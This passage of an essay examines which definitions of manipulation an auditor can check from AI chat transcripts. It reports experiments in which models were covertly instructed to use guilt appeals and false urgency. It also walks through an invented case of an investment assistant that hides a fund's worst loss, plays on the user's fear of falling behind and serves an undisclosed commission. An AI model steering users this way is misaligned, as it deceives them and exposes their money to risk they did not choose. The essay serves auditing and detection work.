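# Which criteria for illegitimate persuasion can be checked from dialogue transcripts

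## What the auditor is looking for and what a transcript contains

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, such as a child's request for a later bedtime or a charity's mailed appeal. Most persuasion is harmless and some of it benefits the hearer, but some is illegitimate, and philosophers have proposed several ways to tell which. The question has become practical because people now consult AI assistants about decisions on money, health and relationships, and those conversations leave a written record.

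Suppose an auditor receives a log, a large collection of conversations from a system in use, and must say which of them contain illegitimate persuasion. For each conversation, the auditor has a transcript of what the two sides typed. The auditor also needs a criterion, a feature proposed to distinguish illegitimate from legitimate persuasion, and must turn it into a question that someone can answer by reading the transcript. Researchers call this step operationalizing the criterion. It is the hard part of the job because the auditor cannot stipulate what the speaker intended or what the hearer was thinking, as a philosopher can when inventing an example.

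### Rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion gives the hearer reasons and evidence to weigh. Coercion leaves the hearer no acceptable alternative, usually through a threat. Manipulation is the usual name for illegitimate persuasion that is not coercion, and its definition is disputed.

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a medical case to show how close rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion can be. The case comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor wants a patient to take a necessary drug. If the doctor explains what the drug does and the patient finds the explanation convincing, that is rational persuasion. If the doctor threatens to stop treating the patient, that is coercion. Faden and her co-authors count a case between these two as manipulation: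 the doctor makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses, and the patient, who is intimidated but not convinced, agrees in order to stay on good terms. Manipulation can also work by trickery, without any pressure. The entry lists ten tactics that a hypothetical man, Irving, might use on a woman, Tonya, including exaggerating the advantages of the choice he favours, nagging her and making her feel guilty.

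*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce the user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the user's decision-making in the process. The paper doesn't count coercion as persuasion, because a person can at least in theory resist persuasion. For an audit, a broader usage that includes coercion is more convenient, since a threat in a chat is also an attempt to change what someone does by communicating with them.

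Real conversations mix these kinds. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body. An auditor who gives that whole conversation one label will lose information, so it makes sense to label single moves first. Whether a single move is manipulative can also depend on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulation if what she plans to do is seriously immoral. Social expectations matter too. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that people expect a sales pitch from an advertiser, but it is much less clear that they expect one from an assistant that acts as a friend or a therapist.

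### Four criteria

Four proposed criteria concern the auditor. Each of them says that persuasion is illegitimate under a certain condition:

- It bypasses the hearer's reason, so that the change of mind does not pass through the hearer's own weighing of the question.
- It offers no new evidence, nothing that bears on the question and that the hearer did not already have.
- It exploits biases, such as the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size.
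- It moves the hearer to a place where a neutral interlocutor, a conversation partner with no stake in the outcome, would not have moved them.

### Wrongs in the process and harms in the outcome

Persuasion can be harmful in how it works or in what results from it. El-Sayed and colleagues call these process harm and outcome harm, and either can occur without the other. Rational persuasion involves no process harm on their account, but it can still end badly. For example, someone may give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Conversely, a teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that later opens up a career, and most philosophers would still see something wrong in how the teacher went about it.

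What an auditor has to prove depends on whether the question is about outcomes or process. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) interpret Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as forbidding subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which is a test of outcomes. A company that wants to know whether its assistant pressures people is asking about process, and a transcript is far better evidence of process than of outcomes.

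The auditor also cannot use the frequency of manipulative techniques as a stand-in for their effect on people's beliefs. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave a model a covert goal of arguing for one side of a choice. They instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, with some participants but gave it no such instruction with others. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such technique when it had the instruction, compared with 8.8% when it did not. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how many people changed their beliefs.

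### What a transcript holds and what it lacks

Two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, are examples of the data an outside auditor can expect. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors chose among models in 2023. *WildChat* (2024) introduced the other log, which comes from a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to record their conversations. The table shows what the releases contain, based on the fields listed in *RAW* (2026), which studies refusals in public logs, and in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026).

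| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, in order | yes | yes |
| Name of the model | yes | yes |
| Language and moderation results | yes | yes |
| Times | no | yes |
| User's country | no | yes |
| Clue that two conversations share a user | no | scrambled internet address, browser details |
| User's ratings | no | no |
| Operator's instructions | no | no |
| User's beliefs before and after | no | no |

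According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), WildChat records to the second when each reply began and when it arrived in full, so the gap between one reply and the next is the most time the user could have spent reading and typing. The evidence of identity is weaker. The same scrambled address in two conversations suggests the same person, but some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Both logs are also selective, since WildChat's users knew they were being recorded and its largest public release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic.

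A company's own log may hold more than the transcript, including user ratings. A rating records whether the user was pleased, not whether the assistant treated them properly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that conversations with Claude that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

Four things are missing from nearly every log, and each of them bears on at least one of the criteria.

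An auditor first needs to know what the hearer believed before and after the conversation, because without this nobody can say that persuasion took place. Experimenters get this information by asking participants. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked to an assistant, and rated the statement again. Two ratings do not show that the assistant caused the difference, since people also change their views when they read about a topic on their own. Akbulut and colleagues therefore gave a third group information cards to flip through instead of a conversation.

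A transcript also leaves out the hearer's reasoning. A user who types "ok, makes sense" may have thought hard for ten minutes or not at all. Experimenters can ask people afterwards what influenced them, as Shen and colleagues did, though the accuracy of the answers depends on how well people understand their own reasoning.

The best evidence is against inferring a hearer's later acts from the views they express at the end of a conversation. In the experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. How much people said they had learned correlated closely with attitude change, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For behaviour the correlation was −0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero. Users occasionally come back and report what they did,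 and Sharma and colleagues found some who had sent messages drafted by the assistant and regretted it. But transcripts mostly don't show users' values and actions, so the study rates the potential for harm and only occasionally actual harm.

Last, the transcript does not include the speaker's instructions or aims. An operator usually steers an assistant with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user does not see. Shen and colleagues wrote such prompts for their study. In one case, a participant could ask whether to start investing, and the assistant had a commercial incentive that it did not disclose. An honest adviser who was enthusiastic about shares might have written much the same answer. Seeing the system prompt would help, but it would not always reveal whether the assistant was manipulating the user, because an assistant can also acquire manipulative habits in training.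 Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a system whose design rewards keeping the user engaged, which can lead to manipulation even if no one wrote an instruction to manipulate.

### Coders, judge models and the quality of labels

Coders must read the transcripts and label them. Reliability is how consistently different coders, or the same coder on two occasions, give the same label. Raw percentage agreement overstates reliability when the thing they are looking for is rare. If two coders each flag one conversation in ten at random, they will agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), almost always because neither flagged anything. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce.

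Validity is how well a label measures what it is meant to measure. Two coders who mark every use of "today" as false urgency will agree perfectly, but both will mislabel a pharmacist's warning that a prescription runs out today. Validity also depends on what the auditor uses the label for. "This reply appeals to fear" may correctly describe a reply and still be poor evidence that the reply was manipulative, since some fears are well founded.

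Logs are too large for people to read in full, so auditors increasingly use a judge model, a language model prompted to label transcripts in place of a human coder. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. About 93% of the replies it flagged contained the technique, and it flagged about 94% of the replies that did. The researchers then had two people label each reply in a harder set, all of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this set the judge matched the human labels 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

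Either the judge or the people could be at fault. In a small comparison on the hard cases, experts agreed with the judge slightly more than chance (an alpha of 0.15) and with laypeople slightly less (−0.046). The researchers take this as a sign that the judge had learned something more stable than lay opinion. It may have, but 0.15 is very low and the sample was small. The safer reading is that nobody has yet produced labels for borderline replies that an auditor could treat as the truth. This matters in practice because borderline replies are the ones that someone will contest.

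### An invented conversation about two funds

The following invented conversation is the test case for every check. Its setting resembles the finance task of Akbulut and colleagues, in which people divided $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one.

A user has $1,000 to invest and tells an assistant on an investment platform that they are leaning toward putting 60% in a steady fund and the rest in a growth fund. They add that they feel behind their friends, who all seem to have started investing years ago. They ask only how the two funds have done. The assistant replies that over the past ten years the steady fund has returned an average of 5% a year and the growth fund 9%, and suggests putting more into the growth fund. Both figures are true, but the assistant does not mention that the growth fund lost 35% in its worst year.

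The user objects that the growth fund sounds a lot riskier. The assistant answers that people who wait to go for growth usually regret it. It then brings up the user's remark about feeling behind their friends and says that going for growth is how to catch up. The user writes that this makes sense and settles on putting 30% in the steady fund.

The money in the growth fund has gone from $400 to $700. In an average year, the new split would earn the user $78 instead of $66. In a year as bad as the growth fund's worst, that fund would lose $245 instead of $140.

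This transcript is more useful than most because the user states a position at the start and another at the end. It still does not show whether they went on to invest, or whether an hour with the two funds' brochures would have led them to the same split. The fund's worst year is also missing from the text, but anyone who thinks to look can find it in the published record. The platform's operator earns a commission on money that goes into the growth fund, and neither the user nor the auditor can learn that from the conversation.

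## Sorting the definitions by what would have to be observed

Three coders could read the conversation about the two funds and raise different objections. One might complain that the assistant did not mention the operator's commission, another that it played on the user's worry about falling behind friends, and the third that the user ended up with more risk than they had planned to take. Each complaint rests on a different fact and needs different evidence. Auditors therefore start by choosing a definition of manipulation and asking where to find the fact that makes the influence wrong. That fact may lie in the words, the speaker's aim, the hearer's mind, the effect on the hearer, or a comparison with what another speaker would have said.

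### Identifying manipulation and judging it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised March 2026) separates two questions about manipulation. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. If an interrogator played on a captured terrorist's emotions to learn where a bomb is, many people would call that manipulation and also think it justified. Showing that an influence is manipulative therefore does not settle whether it is wrong.

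Coders should answer only the identification question. If they are asked to flag "wrongful influence", they will build their moral views into the labels, which then can't serve as evidence that the assistant did something wrong. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein also defines the term before judging whether manipulation is wrong, because a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient out of a serious health risk. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia discusses, holds that manipulation is not even typically bad, because it includes things like soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly. On Cohen's view, a count of manipulative conversations would reveal little about how many users the assistant had wronged.

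Philosophers test definitions with counterexamples. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) connects these counterexamples to the errors an auditor can expect when applying a definition. A definition that is too broad produces false positives by flagging innocent conversations, while one that is too narrow produces false negatives by missing manipulative ones. A philosopher needs only one imagined counterexample, but the same situation may occur thousands of times in a log of a million conversations.

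Definitions based only on the effect on the hearer are a poor way to identify manipulation, though effects matter a great deal for judging how bad a case is. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) sorts existing definitions by whether they concern the outcome of the influence, the process, or a norm that somebody violates. An outcome definition might say that manipulation harms people or reduces their autonomy, but manipulation and harm can each occur without the other. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a victim of manipulation can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically.

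### Hidden influence

Under a definition popular in debates about technology, influence is manipulative only if the hearer is unaware of it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) write in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that "manipulation is hidden influence". In their full definition, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision.

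Framing effects fit this definition well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The two statements carry the same information, and a patient who hears only one of them is unlikely to notice that the wording affected their choice. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the definition but credits it with clearly distinguishing manipulation from coercion, which happens in the open because a threat works only if the victim notices it.

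But a lot of manipulation happens openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide the aim or the method. Buyers at a house viewing may know why the estate agent has baked cookies, and customers who struggle to cancel a subscription often know that the company made it tiresome on purpose. An auditor who looked only for hidden influence would miss all of these, even though nagging is one of the easiest things to see in a transcript.

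Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt or guilt others have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. They consider the attempt at covertness central, although they say the manipulation succeeds only if the target remains unaware. This may be true of some guilt trips, but it is not true of the teenager. An auditor would also have to establish both whether the speaker was trying to hide something and whether the hearer noticed it.

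Hiddenness alone would also produce false positives. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating the patient. Susser and colleagues' full definition excludes this case because it also requires exploiting a weakness. It is harder to decide what has to stay hidden. Klenk lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence came about as candidates, and the choice among them changes whether the funds example counts as hidden influence. The remark about catching up with friends is visible, but the user may not have noticed its pull. The chat doesn't mention the commission, but the platform may have disclosed it on another page. The auditor would need the user's testimony to determine whether the mechanism was hidden, and the platform's other pages to determine whether the commission was.

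Some philosophers say that the manipulator hides an intention, but not necessarily the influence itself. This definition covers the false friend but still doesn't cover the teenager, whose intention to get a phone is obvious to everyone in the house.

### Trickery and induced mistakes

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The standard example is Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

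The main strength of this definition is that it covers people who mislead without lying. Sunstein describes a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out another $90 in fees. The room rate is accurate, but it misleads guests about what they will pay. Similarly, the assistant in the funds conversation gives average returns but leaves out the year the growth fund lost 35%.

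Before using the definition, an auditor has to decide which standard makes a belief or emotion faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Noggle, use the speaker's standard, so that manipulation means trying to induce what the speaker regards as a fault. Others, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. Suppose an adviser believes that a growth fund cannot lose money and persuades a client of it. The adviser is mistaken but not manipulative by the speaker's standard, while the adviser's influence may count as manipulation by an objective standard because the client has acquired a faulty belief.

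The choice of standard greatly affects what evidence the auditor needs. An auditor using an objective standard can compare the transcript with the fund's published record, but one using the speaker's standard has to find out what the speaker believed. When the speaker is an AI system, it is unclear what would count as finding that out. Klenk points out that most people think AI systems lack intentions, and that a definition based on the intention to trick would then miss any manipulation that comes from the system itself.

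The drawback of an objective standard is that the auditor must sometimes settle the question the conversation was about. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) discusses the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle uses it against the narrower view that all manipulation is deceptive, because the appeal to fear contains no obvious deception. The broader trickery definition can count the advertisement as manipulation if the fear was excessive, but to judge that, an auditor has to know how dangerous Goldwater would have been as president.

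Pressure is the main source of false negatives. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Carola may be right to believe him and right to be afraid, so it is hard to say what fault Mark has tried to induce. Noggle revised his account in 2020 to deal with such cases, and developed the revision further in 2025. It holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that in cases of pressure the mistake is acting against one's own better judgement. A parent who buys ice cream after an hour of nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, makes this mistake.

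It is less clear that Carola has acted against her better judgement, because eating a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself could be what that judgement recommends. Even where the revision works, an auditor would need to know what the hearer thought best at the moment of giving in. People occasionally reveal this by typing "I know I shouldn't, but fine", but they usually type only "fine".

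### Pressure

Pressure here means attaching an unpleasant consequence to refusal, one too mild to count as coercion. A doctor uses it when he lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. Nagging, sulking, peer pressure and emotional blackmail all work this way. This definition suits transcripts better than the others do, because the speaker usually has to mention the consequence for it to have any effect. A coder can see that an assistant has said it would be hurt if the user left, and can count how many times it has asked again after a refusal.

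Iago puts no pressure on Othello, though, and neither does the beach hotel on its guests. Defining manipulation solely as pressure would therefore miss most trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most supporters of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation among several.

Pressure can also be innocent. A landlord who reminds a tenant that late rent brings a fee has attached a cost to paying late, and a coder applying a simple rule about costs would flag the reminder. In one of the earliest analyses, published in 1978, Joel Rudinow counted pressure as manipulative only when the speaker aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. This criterion excludes the landlord's reminder, but applying it requires knowing what the speaker supposed about the hearer, which the words alone don't establish.

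In the funds conversation, the assistant doesn't itself impose any penalty or burden on the user for keeping the original plan. It says that people who wait for growth usually regret it, which is a prediction, and it mentions friends whose opinion of the user it can't affect. A coder could reasonably call this an appeal to peer pressure, but the assistant is not one of the peers. Other assistants can impose a penalty or burden themselves. For example, a companion chatbot can express disappointment, and a customer-service assistant can make a user answer ten questions before cancelling a subscription.

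An assistant that can take actions could also apply pressure without putting it into words. Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on someone's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which rearranges the options. In an example he takes from Rudinow, a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man named Smith, who then climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police bring him back, believing he is a danger to himself. The clinic's admitting officer knows he isn't, but now has little choice except to admit him. Similarly, an assistant with access to an account could let a cheap offer lapse and then truthfully report that only the expensive one remains. The transcript would include that report but might not show that the assistant had let the cheap offer lapse.

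### Indifference to revealing reasons

Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect, using a method that was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the hearer. The manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons and picks whatever works, which is sometimes a good argument and sometimes a guilt trip.

Klenk turns the idea into two conditions and counts a speaker who fails either one as manipulative:

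- If the method had not revealed reasons to the hearer, the speaker would have chosen a different method.
- The method that the speaker chooses does reveal reasons to the hearer.

He applies this to an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about the environment. Her arguments reveal reasons to the voters, but she would have dropped them for anything that won more votes. So she fails the condition on how she chooses her method, and she manipulates the voters even though they end up with well-founded beliefs. The trickery definition would not classify this as manipulation, and any coder who saw only her speeches very probably wouldn't either.

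If the condition on what the method reveals is taken literally, an honest teacher whose explanation fails also counts as manipulative. Klenk's later statements of the view avoid this because they depend only on why the speaker chose the method.

The definition works best when nobody intended any harm. Klenk describes a website owner whose software automatically tests different page designs and installs whichever sells most. The winning page may trap customers in subscriptions, although the owner never asked for a trap and may not know about it. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, makes the same point about recommendation systems. Such a system's function is to keep people watching, and it does not choose the next video in order to show them a reason to watch. Because the definition can refer to a system's function, an auditor can apply it without first deciding whether software has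 intentions.

This makes the definition attractive for judging AI assistants, but it may cover too many of them. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and a rater may prefer a reply for its warmth as easily as for its reasons. If such training is enough to count as indifference, every reply from the model is suspect, even a correct recipe. Klenk acknowledges that the definition may classify all generative AI as manipulative, and says it would then be useless for telling legitimate systems from illegitimate ones.

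The same problem arises in everyday cases. Klenk argues against broader definitions by pointing out that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation. But the indifference definition seems to cover the applicant too, because applicants choose the suit to make a good impression, and one morning's clothes reveal very little about how someone works. Jongepier and Klenk mention a possible solution, restricting the definition to situations where the speaker owes the hearer some care about reasons. An auditor would then need to know what an investment assistant, a companion chatbot and a sales chatbot each owe their users.

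To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. In the example of the two funds, an assistant aiming to show the user the reasons on both sides would have mentioned the 35% loss, at the latest when the user said that the growth fund sounded riskier. A careless but honest assistant might also have left it out, so the omission is evidence of indifference but not proof. Klenk presents the test as a first idea and leaves open what counts as revealing reasons.

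### Mixed definitions

Some clear cases of manipulation involve trickery and others involve pressure, so the obvious solution is a definition that accepts either. Rudinow proposed one in 1978. Zachary Kenton and colleagues did something similar for language models in 2021, counting an influence as manipulative if it bypassed reason, tricked the hearer or applied pressure. They argued that a wider definition would make the resulting system safer.

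A wide definition finds more manipulation, but it also produces the false positives of every definition it includes. If three tests each wrongly flag 2% of innocent conversations, and their errors are independent, an audit that flags any conversation failing at least one test will wrongly flag about 5.9% of innocent conversations (1 − 0.98³). Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation has elements of both deception and coercion, which implies a narrower definition. An audit that required both would make fewer false accusations, but it would miss honest nagging and any trick that involves no pressure.

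Klenk objects on practical grounds to joining definitions with "or". A notice that the user is talking to an AI may help against hidden influence but not against pressure, so someone who learns only that 4% of conversations were "manipulative" does not know what to fix. Auditors can meet this objection by recording which test a conversation failed. They lose the convenience of a single number, but that may not matter much.

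Other philosophers doubt that any list of conditions can define manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that none of these features is necessary or sufficient for it. Cohen develops a similar view in which cases lie on a continuum, depending on how closely they resemble the clearest examples. This view probably describes ordinary usage better than any of the strict definitions. Coders using it would score each case instead of marking it yes or no, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each feature and what score counts as manipulation.

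Anne Barnhill's advice is more useful to auditors. She argues that, for many practical purposes, people can stop trying to agree on a definition, identify the feature that prompted the complaint, and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. In the case of the funds, auditors would ask separately about the missing loss figure, the remark about friends and the undisclosed commission.

### Whether any wording is manipulative in itself

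All of this assumes that a reader of the text can recognize at least some of the features, which Klenk doubts. He argues that text classifiers, programs that label passages by their content and are already used for hate speech, are unlikely to work for manipulation. His example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which might be part of a guilt trip or of an ordinary conversation. Emotional language is not a reliable sign either, because some manipulation is unemotional and many emotional appeals are legitimate. Klenk concludes that there is probably no inherent link between the words and their manipulativeness, and that a reliable verdict has to take account of the speaker's motivation or of how the message came about.

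The example is convincing as long as the sentence stands alone. Adding context a little at a time will show how much of the difficulty remains. Suppose Leo sends the sentence to his sister Ana, and "it" is her old car.

If their earlier messages show that Ana did promise him the car, the sentence is an accurate reminder and gives her a reason. If they show that she only said she would think about it, Leo has made a false claim, and a coder who uses the objective version of the trickery definition can flag it. Now suppose she did promise, but has since written that she lost her job and needs to sell the car. Leo sends the same sentence five more times and never responds to her news. A coder can now see pressure, although the wording has not changed.

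Finally, suppose Leo sends the sentence once and then drops the matter. He may believe that promises are important, or he may have learned over the years that Ana gives in when she feels guilty. The transcript is the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside it, such as how Leo behaves in many other conversations, could tell them apart.

So context answers much of Klenk's argument, but not all of it. The rest matters if the definition depends on the speaker's aim or indifference, and hardly matters if it depends on false claims or repeated pressure. An auditor of AI assistants also has more of the context than someone reading the family's messages, because most of what has passed between a user and an assistant is text, while Ana and Leo share a childhood that nobody wrote down. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, the auditor needs those too.

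Klenk's argument is also weaker against a screening tool than against a definition. A classifier can be useful without any inherent link between wording and manipulation, provided that certain wordings are more common in manipulative conversations and someone reads the flagged conversations in full. That reader may still misjudge them. Klenk notes that users have a questionable record of spotting manipulation, and that ordinary judgements about it sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. Akbulut and colleagues found that judge and human labels matched at a near-random rate on borderline replies. This would be expected if wording is a poor guide to whether a reply is manipulative, but coders using different definitions would produce much the same result.

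### What the rules require someone to prove

An auditor who works for a regulator or a company doesn't have a free choice of definition. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it in the same month. The guidelines are not binding, but they break the ban on manipulative systems into conditions that must all hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
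- The techniques aim at materially distorting people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- A person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it too applies only where significant harm has occurred or is likely.

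Because an aim or an effect is enough, a regulator does not have to prove that anyone meant to distort behaviour. The guidelines accept that a system may have learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. This removes the obstacle that Klenk saw in definitions based on intention. But the other conditions are demanding, and a transcript mostly provides evidence about the techniques. In the funds conversation, the user moved $300 into the riskier fund, and would lose $105 more in a year as bad as that fund's worst. Few people would call that significant harm, but they might if the same replies had persuaded someone investing their life savings.

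The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and those with the most advanced models agree to assess this risk along with several others. The code is concerned with the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. Companies therefore have to examine what their models make possible, mainly by testing them. A single chat provides very little evidence of whether a model poses this risk.

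Company rules set a lower bar because they require no proof of harm. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass anyone's rational agency. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is a mixed definition, with elements of trickery and hidden influence. A coder can check accuracy and relevance using the transcript and some outside facts. The constitution's honesty rules do not count a persuasive essay that the user asked for as a lie. The transcript is ideal evidence for this exception because it contains the request.

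OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, says the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasizing some viewpoints. The missing loss figure looks like selective emphasis to anyone who knows the fund's history, but the agenda may not have been the assistant's own, since the operator may have written it into the system prompt.

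Judged by the text alone, the assistant in the funds conversation probably falls short of what both companies ask of their models but probably does not break Article 5. An auditor's report should therefore name the rule or definition behind each finding.

The table lists the fact that someone would have to establish under each definition, with Article 5 in the last row for comparison.

| Definition | Fact needed | Can a transcript supply it? |
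|---|---|---|
| Harm or lost autonomy | A bad effect on the hearer that the conversation caused | Rarely, if the user comes back and reports it |
| Hidden influence | The hearer did not notice the influence and could not easily have done so | No, though it shows what the speaker disclosed in the chat |
| Trickery, speaker's standard | The speaker tried to induce what the speaker regarded as a faulty belief, desire or emotion | No |
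| Trickery, objective standard | The speaker led the hearer toward a belief, desire or emotion that really is faulty | Often, together with outside facts |
| Induced mistake, in cases of pressure | The hearer gave in against their own better judgement | Only if the hearer says so |
| Pressure | The speaker attached a cost to refusal, short of coercion | Usually, if the cost is in the words |
| Pressure on a weakness | The speaker also aimed at a supposed weakness of the hearer | Sometimes, if the hearer mentioned the weakness first |
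| Indifference | The aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method | No, but an obvious omission is a clue |
| Trickery or pressure | Either of the two | Partly, and best if coders record which |
| Resemblance to clear cases | Enough of the typical features, with agreed weights | Partly |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | A technique, a distorted decision and actual or likely significant harm | The technique, but seldom the rest |

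## Checking whether the persuader gave new evidence

Whether the persuader gave the hearer new evidence is a good question to begin with, because much of the answer is in the text. A coder can see that a reply contains a figure without knowing what the speaker wanted or how the hearer felt. The criterion treats persuasion that offers no new evidence as illegitimate, and checking it takes four steps:

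1. Split the persuader's turns into separate claims.
2. Mark the claims that someone could check against a record or another source.
3. Check whether each of those claims is true and whether it bears on the question.
4. Ask whether the claim was new to this hearer.

Software can do the first two steps fairly well. Checking whether the evidence is true requires facts from outside the transcript, and checking whether it is new to the hearer requires facts about the hearer that few logs contain.

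### Splitting replies into claims

One sentence can contain several claims or none. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a tool that uses a language model to split sentences into claims. Claimify removes the parts of each sentence that can't be verified, such as praise or advice. It sets aside sentences whose meaning is unclear even in context, then rewrites the rest as short claims that make sense on their own.

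In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Claimify agreed with three annotators 91.8% of the time about which sentences contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement with each other was poor in the first practice round (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44) and rose to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. Suppose John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the tool extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson measured this problem by adding as much context as they could to each claim and checking it again. The verdict changed for about 12% of Claimify's claims. The problem is probably worse in a chat, where a reply like "it has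 always recovered" makes no sense without the user's question. The tool should therefore also receive the user's turns.

The second step excludes many claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories. Each conversation in the first three experiments contained about 35 claims, but only 12 or 13 were both concrete enough to check and relevant to the theory. The others included vague generalities, value judgements and truisms.

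### Checking truth, relevance and novelty

Truth is easiest to check when the relevant facts are written down. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies AI agents that tell people what they are owed under a policy. The judge model is prompted to list every factual claim the agent made in the whole conversation and check each one against the policy. An agent that states a real fee correctly and then invents a second one has made a false claim.

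Most conversations have no such policy, so researchers use a judge model that can search the web to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Costello and colleagues call a claim false if it scores below 40, while a large study of political persuasion that used the same scale counted only scores above 50 as accurate. A claim that scores 45 would be inaccurate in the stricter study but not false in the other. An auditor should choose the cut-off before looking at the results.

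To judge whether evidence is relevant, the coder has to know what the user was trying to decide. For example, the year a fund opened may be accurate and new to the user without being a reason to buy the fund. Costello and colleagues had a model label whether each claim supported or opposed the participant's conspiracy theory. This was possible because every participant had named one theory at the start. In ordinary chats people change the subject, so there may be no single question against which to judge every claim.

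The least reliable step is judging whether the evidence was new to the hearer. A coder can see when the persuader repeats something the hearer said earlier. A hearer who asks for a figure probably doesn't have it, and one who writes "I had no idea" may be sincere or just polite. Often the transcript contains no clue. Coders should therefore be able to answer "unknown" as well as "new" and "already known", and the auditor should report how often they answered "unknown".

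### Information density and persuasion

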